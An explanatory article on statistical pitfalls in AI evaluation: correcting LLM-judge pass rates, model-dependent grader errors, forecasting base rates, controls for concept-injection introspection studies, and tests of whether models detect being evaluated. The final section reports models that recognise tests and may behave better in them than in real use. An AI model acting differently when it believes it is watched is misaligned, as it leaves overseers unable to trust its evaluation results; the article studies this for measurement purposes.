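
If a grader's error rates are known, its pass rate can be corrected. Let θ be the true share of correct answers. The grader passes correct answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity (its hit rate) and wrong answers at a rate of 1 − specificity (its false alarm rate). The observed pass rate is therefore

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

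Collecting the terms in θ gives

pass rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this estimate in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) apply it to model graders. The estimate's denominator is Youden's J.

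Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.40, and passes 82% of a model's answers. The estimate is 0.22 / 0.36, or about 61%. For 1,000 answers, the numbers behind it are:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 587 | 233 | 820 |
| Failed | 24 | 156 | 180 |
| Total | 611 | 389 | 1,000 |

The raw pass rate is 21 points too high because the grader passed 233 wrong answers and failed only 24 correct ones. Lee and colleagues show that the direction of this bias depends on θ, the share of answers that are correct. For this grader, the two kinds of error balance when about 94% of the answers are correct, and above that level the raw pass rate is too low.

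### The price of the correction

Sensitivity and specificity have to be measured on answers that people have labelled, and any error in them carries over into the estimate. If the specificity in the example were 0.30 instead of 0.40, the estimate would be 46%, and if it were 0.50, the estimate would be 70%. A specificity of 0.40 measured on only 100 wrong answers has a margin of error of about ±0.10, so either value is possible.

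Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the pass rate, n is the number of answers the grader marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people labelled. With n = 1,000 and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% margin in the example is about ±14 points, compared with ±2.4 for the raw pass rate. Having the grader mark a million more answers would only reduce it to about ±12, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

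If people are going to label 200 answers anyway, those labels could be used directly to estimate the true rate. A random sample of that size would give an estimate within about ±7 points, half the margin of the corrected grader. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are above about 85%, and higher still if the true rate is far from 50%. None of the seven graders they tried was good enough on data from Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two replies, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

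The formula worked under better conditions in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to classify pairs of comments by different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a J of 0.84. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and recalculated the result 10,000 times, randomly varying the papers and error rates so that their intervals covered uncertainty in both.

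The formula fails completely when a grader always gives the same answer. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader looking for defects in the work of customer-facing agents reported none in one batch, although people confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less.

### Error rates that depend on whose work it is

Error rates measured by labelling one model's answers apply to other models only if the grader finds every model's mistakes equally easy to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this assumption by having 15 models grade each other without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

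The weaker models' solutions contained more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting an earlier line. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which leaves less for the grader to notice. Whether graders accepted a correct solution depended more on the problem. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so on hard problems they sometimes rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong.

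The effect on a comparison can be large. Suppose two models each get 60% of their problems right, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both but the two specificities that Zhou and colleagues found:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity of the grader | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Observed pass rate | 70% | 90% |
| Estimate using 0.68 for both | 60% | 92% |

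The correction works for the model it came from, but it makes a bad estimate for the other model slightly worse and widens a false gap from 20 points to 32.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

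| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction puts the wrong model ahead by 33 points, with an interval that seems to leave no doubt. Using separate error rates avoids this false confidence, but the resulting interval is too wide to be useful.

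PPI++ gets the direction of the lead right, but its interval excludes the true lead of 4.8 points. It starts from the share of labelled answers that people judged correct, then adds a fraction of the difference between the grader's pass rate on all the answers and its pass rate on the labelled ones. The fraction is smaller for worse graders, so with a useless grader the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In mathematics, where J was higher and more similar for the two models, PPI++ estimated a true lead of 0.3 points as −0.9, and the shared correction estimated it as −8.9.

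Jain and colleagues also assumed fixed error rates for each grader and still got good results. They fitted the error rates and the models' true scores together, using human labels for five models at a time, and predicted the sixth model's score with an average error of 1.2 points. They call this the maximum error, but each round left only one model to predict, so it is the average of six errors. The task was fairly easy, because five of the six models scored between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing the average of the other five models' scores, without using the graders, would have been off by 2.3 points on average.

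Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model's answers and the difference in J between models, with intervals for both. If J is low or clearly differs between models, it is sensible to weaken the claim rather than look for a formula to preserve it.

### Forecasting questions that usually resolve "no"

In forecasting tests, models answer questions about future events, such as whether a law will pass by June. A question "resolves yes" if the event happens in time. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used 965 test questions drawn from news about politics, business, science and sport, and only 28.5% of them resolved yes.

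A model can be right to lean towards "no" on forecasting questions, partly because they have deadlines. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) found that when a big institution had announced a plan and the question was whether it would happen within three months, the answer was almost always no, because big institutions are slow. A similar lean would usually be a fault in a grader or on a picture test.

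How far a forecaster should lean toward yes or no depends on the kind of question, though. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that ForecastBench, a widely used forecasting test, takes many of its questions from fixed templates. One asks whether a share price will be higher on a later date, which should happen roughly half the time. Another asks whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher, which is usually true in spring and false in autumn. A forecaster that applied one base rate to the whole test would do badly on both kinds of question.

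### Comparing a forecast with the base rate

Forecasters normally give a probability, and the usual measure of their success is the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If a share b of the questions resolve yes and a forecaster gives the same probability f every time, the score is

b(1 − f)² + (1 − b)f².

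The best constant forecast is f = b, for which the score simplifies to b(1 − b). A model has to beat that number to show that it knows anything about individual questions. With b = 0.285, the comparison is:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.285 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Always 28.5% | 0.204 |
| The study's model before training | 0.186 |
| The same model, trained to improve its Brier score | 0.165 |

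The untrained model looks 26% better than a forecaster that always gives 50%, but it is only 9% better than one that always gives the base rate. The trained model is 19% better than the base-rate forecaster.

Raw Brier scores from different tests therefore can't be compared. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.132 when it broke each question into smaller ones. That would be an excellent score if 40% of the questions resolved yes, since the base-rate forecaster would score 0.240. If only 15% did, the base-rate forecaster would score 0.128, which is slightly better than Gemini's score.

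*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with the base rate within each group of questions, and compares models with each other only on questions that both answered. Its 3,000 yes/no questions come from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The comparison with the base rate is slightly unfair to the models if the rate is calculated from the same outcomes they have to predict, because nobody could have known it in advance. A rate from older questions of the same kind would be fairer.

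The base rate may also be wrong. Resolving a question as "no" usually requires establishing that an event did not happen, which *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* found difficult for weaker models when the subject was obscure. If a model resolves the questions and defaults to "no" when it finds nothing, forecasters with the same default will score higher.

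### How far models lean in their forecasts

The simplest measure of a forecaster's lean is the average forecast minus the share of questions that resolved yes. If this difference is m, subtracting m from every forecast would lower the Brier score by m² (ignoring forecasts that would go below 0% or above 100%). An average forecast of 40% on the test above would add 0.115², or about 0.013, to the Brier score.

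In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the untrained model's forecasts differed from the actual frequencies by 0.110 on average. Its overall lean toward yes or no can't have been larger than that, so removing the lean would have improved the score by at most 0.012. Training improved the score by 0.021, and a good part of that gain must therefore have come from something else.

In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues reported a lean towards "yes" in twelve models, whose forecasts on 31 questions averaged above 50% although only about half of the questions resolved yes. That is a small set, and the models are long out of date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems now forecast about as well as people with outstanding records, which would be hard if they leaned strongly towards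 either answer.

Asking for a bare yes or no instead of a probability would make even a sensible forecaster look biased. The untrained model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.725, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.84 if the bell curves are equally wide. When 28.5% of the questions resolve yes, a forecaster with that d′ gets the most answers right by saying "yes" to only about 12% of them. It would be right 74% of the time, barely better than the 71.5% it would get by always saying "no".

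Reversing the question can help separate knowledge from a default answer. A forecaster who thinks a law has a 20% chance of passing by June should give an 80% chance that it will not pass by then. If the two probabilities regularly add up to less than 100%, the forecaster tends to give low probabilities whatever the event.

### Asking a model whether it notices an injected thought

Some researchers ask models about their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey used concept injection, in which the experimenter finds a pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as bread, adds it to the model's activity, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected one about 20% of the time and almost never reported one when there was none, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective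 Awareness* (2026).

The 20% would be uninformative without the second figure, because a model that said "yes" at random to one question in five would also reach 20%.

Even when the false alarm rate is near zero, the injection itself may bias the model toward "yes", which isn't a problem in ordinary yes/no tests. The injection adds a pattern to the model's activity in exactly the trials where "yes" is the correct answer. If that pattern makes "yes" more likely after any question, the hit rate will rise while the false alarm rate stays near zero, and the model will seem to have noticed the injection.

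Lindsey therefore asked 20 control questions during injection whose correct answer was "no". Half were factual, such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?", and half were about the model, such as "Do you have a physical form?" According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), the injection did not make "yes" more common on these questions. This rules out a bias toward "yes" strong enough to change any "no" to a "yes", but the questions could miss a weaker bias.

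Suppose the injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 66 on every question:

| Question | "Yes" before injection | "Yes" after injection |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 1% | 40% |
| A question on which the model is undecided | 50% | 99% |
| Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | 0.002% | 0.13% |

The same push raises "yes" by 39 points on the first question but by almost nothing on the last, because the model was already so sure of its answer to the last. Easy control questions are therefore a weak check. A better check would compare the change in log-odds, which would be equal in all three rows, or use control questions on which the model is about as unsure as on the real one.

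### Objections and replies

Godet made this objection in 2025. As *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes it, injection pushed the log-odds towards "yes" by a similar amount on the introspection question and on control questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* made the same comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, with injections at eight layers and five strengths. Because of the result, its researchers used tests that a general push towards "yes" can't affect. The result doesn't show that the Claude models' reports had the same cause, since small models may respond differently to injection.

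*Latent Introspection* (2026) used harder controls. Injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 39.1 points on introspection questions and by less than 0.2 points on questions with obvious answers. But it also raised that probability by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions, which have a definite answer that the model often gets wrong. In several conditions, the probability shifted more on confusing questions than on introspection questions.

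The table shows that a general push would produce the small shift seen on obvious questions. The shift on the confusing questions is harder to interpret. A push large enough to explain the 39.1 points should have moved any question the model was undecided about by much more than 25.8 points, unless the probability of "yes" was already high. That counts against a completely uniform push, but a model can be confidently wrong about a confusing question, and its answer would then hardly move.

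The researchers also replaced the concept's pattern with random noise of the same size, and the shift towards "yes" almost disappeared, so disturbing the model isn't enough to cause the shift. A meaningful pattern could still push the model towards "yes" for reasons unrelated to the model noticing it, and the researchers accept that their controls can't settle the question.

The control in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) kept the experiment's set-up, including the statement that half the trials contained an injection, and changed only the question, to "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" The model always said no without an injection, but said yes up to 12–16% of the time with one. The researchers take the control as evidence that the model's reports about itself are more than a blanket "yes". But if an injection can make the model agree with an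 absurd claim that often, it could make the model agree with a plausible one much more often.

The most convincing replies use questions that can't be answered with "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. For concepts that had not appeared in training, the models also gave the correct name 71.2% of the time. A push towards "yes" can't explain those correct names. But adding the pattern for bread might make the model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it noticed anything, so naming needs its own control.

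A cleaner test would inject the concept while the model reads one of two sentences and ask which sentence it was, with the order varied. Even then, the model might answer correctly without direct access to its own state. Lederman and Mahowald, also cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, investigated whether a model with an altered state detects something odd because the text has become surprising, in which case it would be detecting a mismatch with the text.

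### Asking a model whether it is being tested

Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

A model that often says it is being tested isn't necessarily good at recognizing tests, since a suspicious model would say the same to ordinary users. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore asks models to classify 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model that always answered "test" would be right 55% of the time.

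A model could also appear to recognise tests just by telling chats from coding tasks, because chats make up a larger share of the tests than of the transcripts from real use. The tests include 315 chats and 98 coding tasks that a model carried out as an agent, while the transcripts from real use include 188 chats and 145 such coding tasks. A model that called every chat a test and every coding task real would have a hit rate of 76%, a false alarm rate of 56% and an accuracy of 62%. Calculating the hit and false alarm rates separately for chats and coding tasks removes this advantage.

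Researchers can also avoid asking the model a question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models. In the best layer of each model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an area under the ROC curve above 0.7. A preference for "yes" or "no" can't affect this result, because the model doesn't have to answer. But a probe can rely on any difference between the two sets of prompts, including their format or subject, so its success doesn't prove that the model represents the idea of being tested. A stronger check would use test prompts and real ones that match in format and subject.
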